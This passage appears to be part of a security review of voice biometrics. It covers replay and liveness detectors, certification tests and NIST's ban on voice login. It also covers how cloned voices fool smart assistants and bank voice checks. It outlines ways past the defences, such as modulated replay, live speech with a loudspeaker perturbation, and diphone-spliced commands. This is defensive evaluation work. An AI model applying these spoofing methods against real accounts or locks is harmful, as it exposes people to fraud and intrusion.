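*Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) needs only one microphone and works more like the replay detectors described earlier than like methods that measure the body. The team found that about 70% of the power in a live voice lay below 1,000 Hz. When a phone's loudspeaker played the voice, the same share lay below about 4,000 Hz. Better loudspeakers come closer to a live voice's distribution of power but show fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies. Void summarizes these patterns in only 97 numbers, which makes it fast enough for the engineers who told the team that an extra tenth of a second was too long a delay for a voice assistant.

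Its EER was 0.3% on the team's own recordings and 11.6% on the public ASVspoof 2017 data. An attacker can also correct the spectrum before playing it. If L is the loudspeaker's response at each frequency, then

L × (recording / L) = recording

and the loudspeaker's colouring largely disappears. This is called modulated replay. It requires measuring the loudspeaker, ideally with the same type of microphone as the target's.

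### Vibration through the body

Speaking also vibrates the skull, throat and chest. A sensor in a pair of glasses or an earbud can record that vibration, and software can check whether it matches the sound at the microphone. If a loudspeaker plays a voice while the wearer is silent, the two signals don't match. Ahmed and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 97% for one such system, but users have to buy the device, wear it and keep it charged. An attacker who steals it could presumably supply matching vibrations by speaking. *VibLive* (2020) uses the difference between bone-conducted vibration and airborne sound without a worn sensor.

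### Listening from several directions

Microphone arrays are the most natural liveness sensor for smart speakers. These devices already have several microphones, and their users expect to talk from across a room without wearing or holding anything. An array can also help distinguish a mouth from a loudspeaker, because the two project sound in different directional patterns.

ArrayID, which Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, designed for smart speakers, compares the sound levels at microphones arranged in a ring. In their simplified model, air absorbs a little sound on the way to microphone k, at distance dₖ:

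log(level at microphone k) = log(source level) − a × dₖ

Taking the standard deviation across the ring removes the source level:

array fingerprint = a × standard deviation of the distances

With six microphones, that standard deviation hardly changes as the speaker moves. In a simulation of sources one to three metres away, it varied by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. With two microphones, it ranged from zero to 7 cm, which explains why earlier two-microphone methods needed a fixed position.

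ArrayID's geometry is valid, but its explanation of why people and loudspeakers differ isn't convincing. Absorption is a property of the air, so it should be the same for both, and it is only a few thousandths of a decibel across 10 cm at the frequencies ArrayID uses. The useful differences more likely come from how each source radiates sound and how the room reflects it. If so, the fingerprint depends on the room more than the model implies.

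The team recorded 20 people and 14 playback devices at distances of up to 2.4 metres. ArrayID combines the fingerprint with two other sets of features, and its EER was 0.17%. For that test the researchers split the recordings in half, so the same people and devices appeared in training and testing. Harder conditions gave these accuracies:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Main test | 99.84% |
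| Another room | 99.30% |
| Speaker walking | 98.2% |
| Background noise of 65 decibels | 86.3% |
| People absent from the training data | 93.0% (74.5% for the worst person) |

The result for another room is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one extra room and one playback device. The ten people in that test may also have been in the training data, since performance normally dropped much more for people who weren't. About three minutes of genuine speech from a new user is enough to largely solve that problem. ArrayID also caught between 93% and 100% of modulated replays, depending on the loudspeaker, because correcting the spectrum at one microphone doesn't correct the differences between all six.

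### Known and unknown rooms

ReMASC is the only public collection of real replays recorded with several microphone arrays at once. It contains 9,240 genuine and 45,472 replayed recordings from 55 speakers. Four arrays, with two, four, six and seven microphones, recorded them outdoors, in a quiet room, in a noisy lounge and in a moving vehicle. On the part of ReMASC recorded with circular arrays, Meng and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.8% for ArrayID, 84.4% for their copy of Void and 82.4% for a two-microphone method.

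The directional maps in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* rely on differences in arrival time. Sound from one side reaches some microphones earlier than others. The software delays the signals so that sound from a chosen direction lines up, adds them and measures the power:

power from a direction = |delayed signal 1 + delayed signal 2 + …|²

It repeats this for 91 horizontal and 41 vertical angles, or 3,731 directions, in several frequency bands. A network with about 6,000 parameters then classifies the maps. M-ALRAD, an earlier network by the same researchers, has about 300,000 parameters and learns how to combine the microphone signals.

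With six microphones, the small network's EER was 10.1%, about the same as M-ALRAD's 10.4%. With two, it was 21.6% against 5.2%. The maps also lose precision at high frequencies. For microphones 4.65 cm apart, directions become ambiguous above roughly

c / (2 × 0.0465) ≈ 3,700 Hz

The next table compares EERs with and without the test surroundings in the training data. The constant-Q baseline is the same type of detector used in the early ASVspoof replay contests.

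| Surroundings | Constant-Q, known | Constant-Q, new | M-ALRAD, known | M-ALRAD, new | Maps, known | Maps, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 13.5% | 19.9% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 27.1% |
| Quiet room | 17.4% | 39.9% | 5.8% | 20.3% | 19.2% | 41.6% |
| Lounge | 21.3% | 34.6% | 7.5% | 15.1% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Vehicle | 22.1% | 48.9% | 14.0% | 24.2% | 21.7% | 43.2% |

Every method got worse in new surroundings, and the maps' error rate roughly doubled. Detectors that use a microphone array therefore have the same problem that made single-microphone detectors fail in the replay contests. M-ALRAD held up best, but even at its lowest EER in a new place, 13.8%, it would reject about one genuine command in seven.

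Manufacturers can't record replays in every customer's home, so Neri and Virtanen simulated them. Their software places 107 talkers in random rooms, records each with a simulated attacker's microphone and plays the recording in another room. It uses measurements of how real voices and loudspeakers radiate sound. They also gave M-ALRAD the phase differences between neighbouring microphones, which depend mainly on geometry and less on how the room colours the sound.

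With six microphones, the same detector had its best and worst results on real recordings, an EER of 19.2% in the lounge and 61.8% in the quiet room. It most likely failed in the quiet room because people there spoke from many positions, while the simulated talkers always stood within 10 degrees of straight ahead. Simulating a wider range of positions is easy and may improve this result. Averaged over the four arrays, phase differences lowered the outdoor EER from 53.6% to 46.1%, whereas adding each microphone's loudness raised it to 55.2%.

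### The cues compared

The error rates below come from different tests, so you can't use them to rank the methods. Most of the weaknesses in the last column follow from the physics, and few researchers have tried to exploit them.

| Cue | Hardware | Distance | User effort | Reported error | Way past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop noise (VoicePop) | One microphone | Close to the mouth | Speak close | 6.5% misclassified | Blowing, strong bass, poisoned training data |
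| Sound position (VoiceLive) | Two microphones | Close to the mouth | Hold phone still | – | Several small loudspeakers, in principle |
| Mouth movement (VoiceGesture) | Loudspeaker and microphone | Phone range, or 1 m with an array | Enrol movements | 1.2–1.3% EER | Skilled mimicry |
| Magnetic field (MagLive) | Compass sensor, two microphones | Close | None | 0.77% EER | Loudspeaker without a coil |
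| Power pattern (Void) | One microphone | Not fixed | None | 0.3–11.6% EER | Modulated replay |
| Body vibration | Worn sensor | On the body | Wear a device | About 3% of attacks missed | Stolen device |
| Array fingerprint (ArrayID) | Four or more microphones | Tested to 2.4 m | About 3 minutes of speech | 0.17% EER | Noise, some modulated replays |
| Acoustic maps | Two to seven microphones | Across a room | None | 10–22% EER by array | Unfamiliar room |

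Most of these cues are lost over the telephone. Pop noise and most of the bass that Void examines are too low in frequency for a traditional line to carry, and VoiceGesture's tone is far too high. A call carries only one audio channel, so the differences between microphones are lost, and it carries no magnetic or vibration data.

A bank's app could collect the missing measurements, but the caller controls the phone. An attacker who can replace the microphone signal may also be able to replace the compass readings, perhaps with ones saved from a genuine login. Liveness checks are therefore much stronger where the service controls the sensors, as in a smart speaker or a door lock.

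### Does liveness stop adversarial audio?

*MagLive* argues that a liveness check also covers adversarial attacks because they too rely on loudspeakers. This argument works when a loudspeaker plays the whole recording. Meng and colleagues played 100 examples of VMask, the perturbation hidden under speech, and 100 distorted commands aimed at speech recognizers. ArrayID detected all 200 because the sound still came from a loudspeaker, even though VMask had changed the voiceprint.

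The argument is much weaker if the attacker speaks live and a loudspeaker adds only the perturbation, as in PhyTalker. The microphone then picks up the attacker's breath. A perturbation 20 dB quieter than the voice has 1% of its power, so it would barely change a map of where the sound comes from.

The loudspeaker's magnetic trace is weaker too. At the same distance, playing a sound 20 dB quieter takes about a tenth of the current, so the coil's field is also about a tenth as strong. If the loudspeaker is twice as far away, it needs twice the current to keep the perturbation equally loud at the phone, but the field at the phone still drops to a quarter. MagLive's distance check might not help, because the loudest source is the attacker's mouth, which is close to the phone.

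In the meeting-room experiment described earlier, live speech with a perturbation usually got past an ordinary replay detector. There seems to be no published test of this attack against a magnetic, movement, vibration or array check. The closest result is from Void, which detected 98.2% of replays combined with live voices, but a replayed voice gives a detector much more signal to pick up than a faint perturbation does.

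VoiceGesture may have the best chance of stopping a live attacker, because it compares the speaker's lip and jaw movements with the customer's. The perturbation changes the voiceprint but not how the attacker's lips and jaw move. When people spoke someone else's passphrase without trying to copy that person's mouth movements, VoiceGesture told them apart from that person with close to 100% accuracy. An attacker would also have to imitate the customer's movements, and the perturbation would have to work on that imitated speech.

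## Standards, testing and certification

Most of the liveness results above come from the people who designed the methods. A bank that wants independent evidence can look for a laboratory test under ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for presentation attack detection. Part 3 defines the error rates and what a test report must contain, but leaves the choice of attacks and the pass mark to laboratories and certification programmes.

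### How a laboratory tests a voice system

Testers group attacks made by the same method into a "species". Attacks within a species differ only in whose voice they copy. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, sorts voice attacks into three levels of difficulty in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

| Level | Attacker | Voice attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | No special skill, up to a day | A recording of any words, made and played on ordinary equipment |
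| B | Proficient, up to a week | A recording of the passphrase, a passphrase spliced from other recordings, high-end recording and playback, or cheap cloning software that needs only short recordings |
| C | Expert, more than a week | Advanced cloning software with long recordings or a large database, or skilled mimicry |

A FIDO laboratory tests six attack types, called species, from Level A and eight from Level B, but none from Level C. Each model of recorder or loudspeaker counts as a separate species, so the six Level A species could all be the same simple replay attack played through six different loudspeakers. The line between Levels B and C also looks dated, because free software can now clone a voice well from a few seconds of speech.

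The laboratory enrols 15 volunteers, records them, and prepares one attack per volunteer for each of 14 attack species, or 210 in all. It checks the quality of each attack, for example by trying it on another verifier that has no spoofing detector. Testers then present each attack ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species. The product may accept at most 10 of the 150 for any species to meet the stricter of FIDO's two pass marks, or at most 22 to meet the more lenient one.

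iBeta, an American laboratory, uses six species and its own three levels. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* describes the limits. At Level 1, testers have eight hours and $30 of materials per species, and a single successful attack fails the product. At Level 2 they have two to four days and $300, and up to 1% of attacks may succeed. Level 3 allows 5%, but the testers must be experienced and have a week per species. The volunteers cooperate and supply good recordings, which makes the test harder to pass than one with material gathered secretly.

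### Three error rates

Laboratories report three rates that the speech contests don't use:

APCER = attacks of one species classified as bona fide / all attacks of that species

BPCER = bona fide presentations classified as attacks / all bona fide presentations

IAPAR = attacks of one species accepted as the victim / all attacks of that species

APCER and BPCER (attack and bona fide presentation classification error rates) measure a spoofing detector on its own, while IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) measures the complete system, including the verifier.

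The vendor fixes the threshold before the test, whereas an EER or a minimum a-DCF uses a threshold that the evaluators choose afterwards. The laboratory also reports results separately for each species, or type of attack instrument, because one that usually succeeds might not be apparent from an average. FIDO requires the laboratory to report the attack success rate for the most successful species, and the product fails if that rate is above the limit.

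### What a clean result can prove

If each attack has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of n attempts succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a success rate of 7% and 42 attempts,

0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05

If none of 42 independent attack attempts succeeds, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 7%. For larger tests with no successes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 2% for 150 attempts.

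But ten plays of one recording aren't independent. The words, the voiceprint and the traces of synthesis are nearly the same each time, and only the noise and the position of the loudspeaker vary. If the first play fails, the other nine will probably fail too. A standard correction is

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of plays per recording and r is the correlation between their outcomes. The table applies it to 15 recordings played ten times each, with no successes.

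| Correlation r | Effective attempts | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

If the correlation between plays of the same recording is above about 0.29, even a perfect score on 150 attempts does not establish a rate below 7%. At a correlation of 0.5, playing each recording 100 times instead of ten raises the effective number of attempts only from 27 to 30, so recording more people would help much more.

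FIDO's pass mark is weaker still, because it applies to the observed rate of accepted attacks. A product that accepts 10 of 150 attacks (6.7%) passes, although its true rate could be as high as 11% even if all the attempts were independent.

### Voice products with a laboratory result

iBeta's public list, which runs to July 2026, has more than 200 entries, but only two are identifiable as voice products. Borgstrom (2024), iBeta's director of biometrics, reports that none of 900 attacks succeeded against Voice Shield, a detector from the Spanish company Veridas. iBeta (2025) reports the same for 1,800 attacks on software from Youverse, half of them on an Android phone and half on an iPhone.

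Both were Level 1 tests, which use only simple, readily available methods. According to Biometric Update's *Veridas voice biometrics confirmed compliant with ISO PAD standard in iBeta test*, the testers played recordings of real voices through a loudspeaker, and synthetic voices were outside the scope. Veridas says its product also detects synthetic voices, but the test provides no evidence for or against that claim.

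The two letters also omit the BPCER, which appears only in reports that iBeta doesn't publish. iBeta's limit is 15%, so a detector could reject 1,500 of 10,000 genuine callers and still pass. The actual rates may be far lower, but a bank would need to ask the vendor for the full report to find out. The bank would also need its own test on telephone audio, because both letters cover apps on particular phones.

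Few of the best-known voice companies have a voice entry on the list. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* names Pindrop, Daon and Veridas as leading providers. Of these, only Veridas has one, and Daon's entries are for face recognition. Vendors choose whether to publish and can use other laboratories, so a missing entry doesn't mean that a product failed or went untested. iBeta also stresses that its letters confirm conformance with the standard's testing and reporting rules and don't certify the product.

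FIDO's programme issues certificates and explicitly covers voice, but that doesn't mean any voice product has earned one. A biometric component inside a FIDO login device must compare the voice on the device, so this type of certificate wouldn't cover a bank that compares voices on its own servers. According to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*, login devices that use biometrics need a certified component only at FIDO's authenticator Level 3 and above.

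Voice is less prominent in two other schemes. Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating security products, and in 2023 its biometrics group listed public tests for fingerprints, eyes, faces and veins, but not voices. Android divides biometric unlocking into three classes, the strongest of which allows at most 7% of spoofs to succeed. The classes don't explicitly exclude voice, but phone makers mainly use them for fingerprints and faces.

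### NIST's ban on voice comparison

In July 2025, NIST ruled out voice for logging in to US government services. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, write: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." In the guideline, "SHALL" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation. The volume, known as SP 800-63B-4, permits other biometrics under these conditions:

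| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| Use them only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone holding a secret key | Required |
| Offer a non-biometric alternative | Required |
| False match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, measured with zero-effort impostors | Required |
| False non-match rate below 5% | Recommended |
| Presentation attack detection | Required for faces, recommended for irises and fingerprints |
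| IAPAR below 0.07 | Recommended |
| After 5 consecutive failures, a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt | Required |
| After 50 consecutive failures, no more biometric logins | Required |

The two retry limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system has presentation attack detection that meets the guideline's requirements. Those are generous allowances. If an attack succeeds 7% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

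1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

The physical authenticator therefore provides much of the protection, because an attacker with a perfect copy of someone's face would still need their phone.

The guideline applies to US federal information systems, except national security systems. Other organizations can adopt it voluntarily, so it doesn't oblige a private bank to stop using voice login.

The guideline's change log lists the ban as a change since the previous edition, which dates from 2017. NIST was giving biometrics a larger role while drafting that earlier edition. Pomcor's *Comments on the Recommended Use of Biometrics* (2017) welcomed the draft's recommendation of presentation attack detection and urged NIST to make it compulsory immediately.

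NIST gives several reasons for limiting biometrics in general, but no specific reason for excluding voice. False match rates don't account for deliberate impersonation, comparisons are probabilistic, and few systems can revoke a stolen biometric. Central storage raises privacy concerns. Biometric characteristics aren't secrets, since other people can often obtain them without consent. NIST's examples are faces, fingerprints and irises, all of which it still permits.

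The guideline may treat voice differently because voices are easy to clone, but it doesn't mention cloning in this context. Ordinary phone calls would have trouble meeting its other rules anyway. A service that compares biometrics centrally must authenticate the sensor, or the device containing it, before capturing a sample, and must send the sample over a protected channel. A bank or agency that answers a phone call can't authenticate the caller's microphone.

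### The vendors' side

No voice vendor seems to have published a reply to the ban on voice, perhaps because vendors had little warning. The second draft's passage on presentation attacks, as quoted in Meier's comments for the face recognition company FaceTec, doesn't mention voice. It recommended detection for faces without requiring it, and set a target IAPAR of 0.15. FaceTec asked for compulsory testing and a target of zero. The final version moved partway toward those requests and added the ban in the same passage.

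The biometrics company BIO-key objected to NIST's general reasons in comments on the first draft. It argued that biometrics were never meant to be secret. Their security, it said, depends on integrity, or assurance that the measurement really comes from the customer, and the draft's own safeguards would provide that. This argument is good for a fingerprint reader built into a trusted phone but much weaker for an ordinary telephone call, which provides no such assurance.

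Voice vendors could also fairly complain that the ban ignores performance, because it would exclude a voice product that met every numerical target even though a fingerprint product with the same results would qualify. But the false match target alone would be hard to meet. Biometric Update's *KSV voice biometrics accuracy confirmed to ISO/IEC standard by BixeLab* describes a 2021 laboratory test of one voice product, which had a false match rate of 0.87%, 87 times NIST's limit, and a false non-match rate of 5.01%.

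The test was also too small to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000. With no errors at all, a laboratory needs about

3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

independent comparisons between different people to establish that rate with 95% confidence. This test had 28,576 comparisons, including those between recordings of the same person. Verifiers have improved since 2021, and a modern one might do much better, but a vendor would need a large test to prove it.

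### Testing for injected audio

ISO/IEC 30107 doesn't cover injection attacks. Laboratories have begun testing for them against CEN's technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, mainly in face recognition. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that iProov's face system passed at the "High" level and that the CEN specification will be the starting point for an international standard.

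The ballot text for the standard *Biometric data injection attack detection* covers systems that use one or more types of biometric, so it could apply to voice. It doesn't include presentation attack testing, so a vendor would need separate tests for a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker and the same clone fed into the system digitally.

Assessors are also starting to check for injection defences. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, published criteria for SP 800-63B-4 in 2026. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the new edition's requirements include injection attack detection. Certificates for the previous edition remain valid, and their holders can switch at their next three-yearly assessment. A service certified under the older rules could therefore keep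 its certificate until then without meeting the newer ones, including the ban on voice.

### Attacks missing from the tests

No public certification scheme seems to require a test with adversarially perturbed speech. None of FIDO's example attack species for voice is an adversarial perturbation, and iBeta's Level 1 allows only simple, readily available attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3 would allow such a test, because it leaves the choice of species to the laboratory, and FIDO requires four of the eight Level B species to suit the product's technology. But computing a perturbation that still works when played through a loudspeaker probably takes expertise that FIDO assigns to Level C, which its laboratories don't test.

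FIDO excludes twins and recommends switching off retry limits during testing. Without the limits, testers can make enough attempts to measure an error rate, but the result doesn't show how well the limits would stop someone who uses repeated queries to improve an attack.

A laboratory could add perturbations to its tests without changing its basic method. It could pair each of the 15 enrolled volunteers with an impostor, compute a perturbation for each pair using publicly available verifiers, and play the results through a loudspeaker as one more species of attack instrument. Attacks with a live impostor would take more work, because a person would have to repeat the phrase for every attempt while a loudspeaker played the perturbation.

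## Speaker recognition on voice assistants

Voice assistants use speaker recognition mostly for personalization, such as deciding whose calendar to read out, whereas banks use it to decide whether to let a caller in. Google calls its version Voice Match, Amazon calls its version voice ID, and Apple's Siri can also learn its owner's voice. A mistake in personalization usually has minor consequences, such as playing the wrong playlist. Speaker recognition becomes authentication if the assistant relies on the voice to decide whether someone may spend money, read private messages or open a door.

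### Teaching an assistant a voice

As of March 2026, Google lets people enrol in Voice Match once for their whole account, and it then works on phones, watches and smart speakers. People need Voice Match to start Gemini, Google's language-model assistant, by saying "Hey Google". They have to train it separately for each language, and a voice model expires after 12 months without use.

Up to six people in one home can enrol in Google's Voice Match. According to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*, Google's servers create the voice model and the household's devices store it. When someone speaks, the device sends the model to Google, which uses it to check who is talking and then deletes it. If the voice doesn't match, the device treats the person as a guest and withholds personal results such as calendar entries. But if nobody has enrolled and the owner has allowed personal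 results, anyone who speaks can get those results.

Alexa can learn a voice from set phrases or from ordinary conversation. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that the company stores the voice model in the cloud, updates it over time, and deletes it if Alexa hasn't recognized the person for 18 months. Alexa+, the newest version, lets people make follow-up requests without repeating the wake word. It can also send emails from a linked account, so an attacker has more to gain from misusing it.

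*On-Device Voice Authentication with Paralinguistic Privacy* (2022) describes Siri as recognizing a voice it has been trained on and personalizing its answers to that speaker, but Apple may have changed the details since.

### When there is no match

Voice assistants usually carry out requests from people they don't recognize, so that guests can play music and set timers, whereas a bank's verifier turns away unrecognized callers. In an example from Amazon's developer guide *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill*, Mary is visiting John and Jane and asks their device for a ride. Alexa doesn't recognize her, so the ride-hailing skill (a third-party app for Alexa) books the ride on John's account, which he has linked to the device.

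Mary can therefore use her ordinary voice to get a ride charged to John's account. If Jane had linked an account, a perfect clone of her voice would charge that account instead. Parental controls can fail in a similar way. If a parent relies on voice ID alone to turn on the children's version of Alexa, and Alexa doesn't recognize the child, the controls don't apply.

### What needs more than a voice

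The next table combines rules from Google and Amazon with instructions from two lock makers, Solity (2026) and eufy (*How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa*).

| Request | Does the voice have to match? | What else is needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal results on a shared Google device | Yes, once someone has enrolled | Nothing |
| Order goods from Amazon through Alexa | Only if the owner chooses this | A spoken code, if the owner chooses this |
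| Use an Alexa skill with mandatory PIN confirmation | Yes | A PIN |
| Use an Alexa skill with optional PIN confirmation | Depends on the skill | A PIN, if the user has turned this on |
| Unlock a door through Alexa | A matching voice isn't enough | A four-digit PIN |
| Unlock the eufy lock through Google Assistant | A matching voice isn't enough | A spoken code |

On a phone, the lock screen can provide another safeguard. iPhone owners, for example, can turn off Siri while the phone is locked.

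Alexa gives skills a confidence level for the speaker's identity. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, updated in July 2026, defines level 400 as a voice match plus a PIN and anything lower as voice recognition alone. If PIN confirmation is optional and the user has turned it off, Amazon's sample code completes the request without a PIN.

An older GearBrain article quotes Google as warning that someone who sounds like the owner might be able to send an email, make a payment or view the calendar. Google doesn't repeat the warning in its current instructions for setting up Voice Match. It does promise there that Google Assistant won't give personal results to a voice it doesn't recognize as the owner's, but this doesn't protect against a voice clone good enough to be recognized as the owner.

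### A difficult place to recognize people

A wake phrase lasts about a second, and a verifier makes several times as many errors on speech that short as on longer speech. An assistant can also use the command that follows, but many commands are only a few words long.

Voice assistants recognise speakers less reliably from a distance, because a voice three metres away arrives about 20 dB weaker than one at 30 cm, while the room's echoes and the television stay as loud. The people in the room are also often related, which makes their voices harder to tell apart.

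Enrolling more people gives a stranger more voices to match. If a stranger has an independent 1% chance of matching each of six enrolled people, the chance of matching at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

A stricter threshold would reduce this, but the family would notice the extra misses every day. If they make 40 personal requests a day, two fail at a 5% miss rate and eight fail at 20%. Manufacturers have good reason to choose a lenient threshold, because most households have few impostors but many users who get impatient when requests fail.

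He, Kundu and Ahamad (2024) tested Alexa's speaker recognition in *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants*. They enrolled 20 synthetic voices, one at a time, and played commands in the voices of other speakers of the same sex. Without a PIN, Alexa could assign a confidence level of 0, 100, 200 or 300. In 44 of 180 pairings (24%), the wrong voice scored 200 or 300, which would have been enough for a skill that accepted level 200, even though none of the voices was imitating the owner's.

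### Tests with cloned commands

Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, cloned the voices of 14 people. Each participant recorded 20 sentences, which SV2TTS, an early zero-shot text-to-speech system, used to generate seven Alexa commands in that person's voice. The participants played the commands through a loudspeaker six inches from a phone running the Alexa app. Alexa responded to 62.2% of the 98 clips as it did to the person's real voice. For every participant, at least two commands worked. Successful commands included requests to check email and hear calendar entries.

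That figure probably overstates how often Alexa mistook the clone for the person it copied. In a few extra tests, another person's voice also reached data that voice profiles were supposed to protect. The most direct test, asking Alexa who was talking, worked for only 5 of the 14 clones. Some of the other commands may have worked because Alexa didn't recognize the voice and used the account holder's data by default, as in Mary's case.

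The same team tried the clones on WeChat, a messaging and payment app that let users log in by voice. Nine of the 14 participants logged in with at least one clip, but on average only about 1.3 of the six clips per person worked. WeChat allowed six voice attempts a day.

Later studies report widely different success rates. *On-Device Voice Authentication with Paralinguistic Privacy* reports average success rates of 70–95% for spoofed commands on Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, with 20 participants. But its commands included asking for the time and setting a timer, which an assistant would normally do for anyone. *Hello Me, Meet the Real Me* (Bilika, Michopoulou and colleagues, 2023) found that commands in synthesized voices led assistants to perform unauthorized actions in just over 30% of experiments.

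Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, tried six types of attack on commercial systems, including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and found the systems more resistant than earlier research had suggested. Attacks played over the air worked especially poorly against the latest versions. However, QFA2SR's perturbed recordings had sometimes fooled Siri. Differences in the attacks and in the definition of success probably explain much of the disagreement. For example, a cloned voice has to pass a voice check to wake a phone, but may not have to pass one to ask an already active assistant for the time.

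He and colleagues cut recordings of real people into diphones and joined these into nine commands, without neural cloning. They tried the commands on Alexa profiles enrolled with synthetic versions of the same people's voices. Alexa understood 169 of the 180 commands and gave the highest voice-only confidence level, 300, for 19 of the 20 profiles. The audio went digitally into a web version of Alexa, so no loudspeaker or room degraded it. One command was for a Chevrolet skill to unlock a car, but the researchers' own test skill received the requests, so the result doesn't show that a real car would have opened.

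The researchers also report that half the commands succeeded with 30 seconds of the victim's speech, and 80% with four minutes. When the victim's recordings lacked a diphone, the software borrowed it from another speaker of the same sex. They chose these donors because their voices already scored highest, on average, against other people's profiles. Some of the success with short recordings may therefore come from a donor who resembles many people, like the "wolf" in earlier research, rather than from copying the victim.

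The newest of these tests dates from November 2024, before the release of Alexa+, so all of the rates may be out of date. Voice cloning has improved since then, and the assistants' makers may have improved their speaker recognition too. Tests of 2026 clones on Alexa+ and Gemini would be much more useful than another average of the old figures.

### One purchase and one front door

An attacker needs a way to make sound near the device, a sample of the owner's voice, and a useful command. He et al. suggest that malware on a nearby laptop could record the owner through its microphone and play commands through its loudspeakers. Their synthesis program and its data took up only 21 MB, compared with 158 MB for a neural system. But a relative or flatmate has easier access than a hacker and may already sound like the owner.

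An attacker who asks Alexa to order headphones may not need a voice clone, because Amazon turns on voice purchasing by default and limits it to recognized voices only if the owner selects that option. With the limit on, a stranger's ordinary voice should usually fail, but a good clone could pass. The limit doesn't cover Kindle books, other digital purchases or Amazon Pay transactions, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*.

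The spoken code would stop the cloned voice, since each guess at four random digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Even without a code, an outsider would gain little from ordering the headphones, because Alexa uses the account's default delivery settings. The headphones would normally go to the owner's address and appear in the order history. Third-party skills are riskier, since Amazon's purchasing settings may not cover them and some purchases, such as taxi rides, can't be returned.

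Now suppose the attacker asks Alexa to unlock the front door. When Amazon introduced unlocking, Consumer Reports reported that it was off by default, that turning it on required the account password and a new PIN, and that people had to say the PIN every time. Three wrong PINs disabled the feature. Solity's instructions from January 2026 still require a four-digit PIN for unlocking by voice. If the three-attempt limit still applies, an attacker who guesses has a chance of

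3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

of getting in, however good the clone is.

Because the owner says the PIN aloud, malware or a visitor's phone could record the whole request and play it back later, with the right voice and the right PIN. A voice check wouldn't help against that replay. Requiring an unlocked phone would, and so might a liveness check like the one Meng and colleagues built for the microphone arrays in smart speakers. In 2024, He and colleagues wrote that voice assistants weren't using the liveness checks researchers had proposed.

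Voice assistants protect private information less strongly than door locks. A recognized voice may be enough to hear someone's calendar or messages, and no delivery address or return policy limits the damage, as it can with a purchase. Sometimes the voice doesn't have to match. Amazon warns that anyone using a person's devices may be able to access notes that person asked Alexa+ to remember.

### Was it ever meant as security?

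Amazon tells developers that "Personalization isn't authentication" and that they should not use it for sensitive information or when it is essential to know who someone is. On this view, the tests with cloned voices fooled a feature that nobody had promised was secure. The feature does its job if it picks the right playlist most of the time, and a household that wants security can use a PIN.

But Amazon lets customers restrict purchases to recognized voices and tells them this ensures that only recognized household members can place orders. It also sends Alexa skills a field called "authenticationConfidenceLevel", even when the only evidence is a voice. In 2019 it promoted Uber and Vodafone as early users of voice profiles in skills. Google has run a pilot in which Voice Match confirmed purchases. It is understandable that customers and developers treat voice recognition as a form of access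 control.

The makers' defence works well for door locks, where they require a PIN, but less well for calendars and messages, because Google tells people that Voice Match keeps personal results from unrecognized voices. People who share a home with someone they don't trust would be safer turning off personal results on shared devices, although that removes much of the reason for enrolling a voice.

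## Voice login at banks, call centres and government agencies

Banks and government agencies use voice as a security check, and on the phone they have only a single channel of low-quality audio. To enrol in Voice ID at Lloyds Bank, a customer phones the bank, proves their identity in the usual way and agrees to be recorded. On later calls they enter their details and say "My voice is my password". According to Microsoft's *Use cases for Speaker Recognition*, the software for this type of login usually checks the words as well as the voice.

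Pindrop, an American call-centre security company, offers a passive system, which does not require a set phrase. The company says the system needs about 10 seconds of speech to enrol someone and about two seconds to recognize them later. In one test described earlier, cutting recordings to two seconds roughly tripled a verifier's error rate.

The voice is rarely the only evidence. Gatekeeper, a widely used product from Nuance, also examines the caller's number, device, location and network. It looks for signs of a SIM swap, in which a fraudster moves the victim's number to another SIM card. A "risk engine" then combines the signals. In the simplest version, with independent signals,

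odds of fraud after = odds of fraud before × R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × …

where each R is how many times likelier a signal is in a fraudulent call than in a genuine one. Nuance uses neural networks for this step, which can allow for signals that overlap.

A voice match gives callers access to different things at different banks. An older Lloyds Bank description of its automated service lists balances and recent transactions. Other banks say they require further checks before moving money. But a thief can also use account information. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes a woman who believed a criminal was calling from her bank because he knew what she had bought.

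### What survives the phone line

Besides removing high frequencies, a traditional phone line compresses the sound. The standard landline codec takes 8,000 samples a second and stores each in 8 bits, giving

8,000 × 8 = 64,000 bits per second

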